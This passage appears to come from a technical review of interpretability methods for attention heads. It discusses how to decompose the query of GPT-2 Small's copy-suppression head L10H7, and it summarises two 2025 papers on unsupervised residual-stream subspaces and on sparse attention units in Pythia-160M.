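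They also measured how much of a score these features explain. They took the part of the query that encodes place in the list, then the part of the remainder that encodes identity, and treated the rest as unexplained. In their example, the unexplained part contributes visibly to the scores. If the directions for place and identity overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever feature is taken first, so the size of each part depends partly on the order in which the features are taken.

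Like the split of L10H7's query, this procedure removes what researchers can name and leaves a remainder. Testing more features can make the remainder smaller.

For L10H7, the obvious feature to test is the identity of the predicted token. Testing the whole vocabulary would probably not work, because tens of thousands of tokens have to share 64 dimensions. When variables in the toy heads needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them together and the estimated dimensions became wrong. A set of ten names would be more manageable. The matching key would come from the name the model is predicting and the other key from a name it isn't, with the order and number of mentions balanced across texts.

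ΔC is linear in the query, so it can also be split into two matrices, one calculated from q∥ and one from q⊥, the query parts defined by the predicted name's unembedding vector. If the matrix for q⊥ were close to zero, the orthogonal component would contain little information that helps L10H7 match these names. If the two matrices had similar query directions, the orthogonal component would mostly duplicate the prediction. Different directions would suggest that the head has a second way of identifying the name. A signal that draws attention to all names equally, or to the start marker, would not appear in either matrix.

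### Dividing up the whole residual stream

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents a method that needs neither labels nor a dictionary. The method rotates the residual stream and divides its coordinates into blocks, then adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, vectors from different tokens lie as close as possible to their nearest neighbours. A block's vectors tend to fall along a limited number of directions if the block holds one variable, such as the previous word, and are more spread out if it mixes unrelated variables. The method merges blocks that still share a lot of information.

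The blocks add up exactly to the original vector, so there is no reconstruction error. But a block can still be hard to interpret. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn found blocks for the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic, but some small blocks had no clear meaning.

They tested the blocks by replacing them one at a time with their values from another sentence. If a block corresponds to a variable, changing that variable should affect the model mainly through that block. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly over the blocks and close to 1 when it is all in one. The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for blocks made by grouping sparse autoencoder features.

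In one test, on the subject's name at layer 8 in the indirect-object task, the coefficient was 0.50, below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory, although it rose to 0.79 when they adjusted for the variance of each block. Information about names may therefore be spread over several blocks by the time it reaches the name movers.

None of the five tests covered L10H7. One could use the head's query weights to find which blocks it reads, then check whether the orthogonal component comes mainly from one of them. But each block has at least 32 dimensions, half as many as L10H7's query, so a single block could contain both the predicted token's unembedding vector and an unrelated signal.

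### A copy-suppression unit in Pythia

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace an attention layer with many small heads that each write in only one direction. Only a few are active at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace a layer's 12 original heads, and 64 are active at a time. Training makes their combined output match the original layer's, so nobody has to specify beforehand what each one does.

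He et al. identify a unit in layer 8 as a copy-suppression head because it attends to the previous subject of a sentence and suppresses its repetition. This is the second direct result for copy suppression from learned components. They searched for such units by removing a unit's output and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. This gives causal evidence about what the unit does, but not about which part of the query makes it attend to the subject.

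The method simplifies what heads write much more than what they read. In Pythia, each group of 64 units shares query and key weights, and those weights keep all 64 dimensions of an original head. Performance fell sharply when He and colleagues used fewer dimensions. They suggest that even a single unit may need several query directions. If so, a copy-suppression unit is unlikely to read only one simple signal.

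A unit may also read different information than the original heads do. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, the units left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. That share rose to 12.4% when He and colleagues fixed the units' query and key weights to those of the original heads, so the units had learned to use somewhat different information. Only about half of the units correspond mainly to a single original head. Even a complete description of the copy-suppression unit's query would therefore have to be checked against the original model.

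He and colleagues also compared the errors of their units with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers. The two methods tended to fail on the same tokens, with errors in related directions. If both methods found nothing unusual in the query of a copy-suppression head, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both could be missing the same signal.
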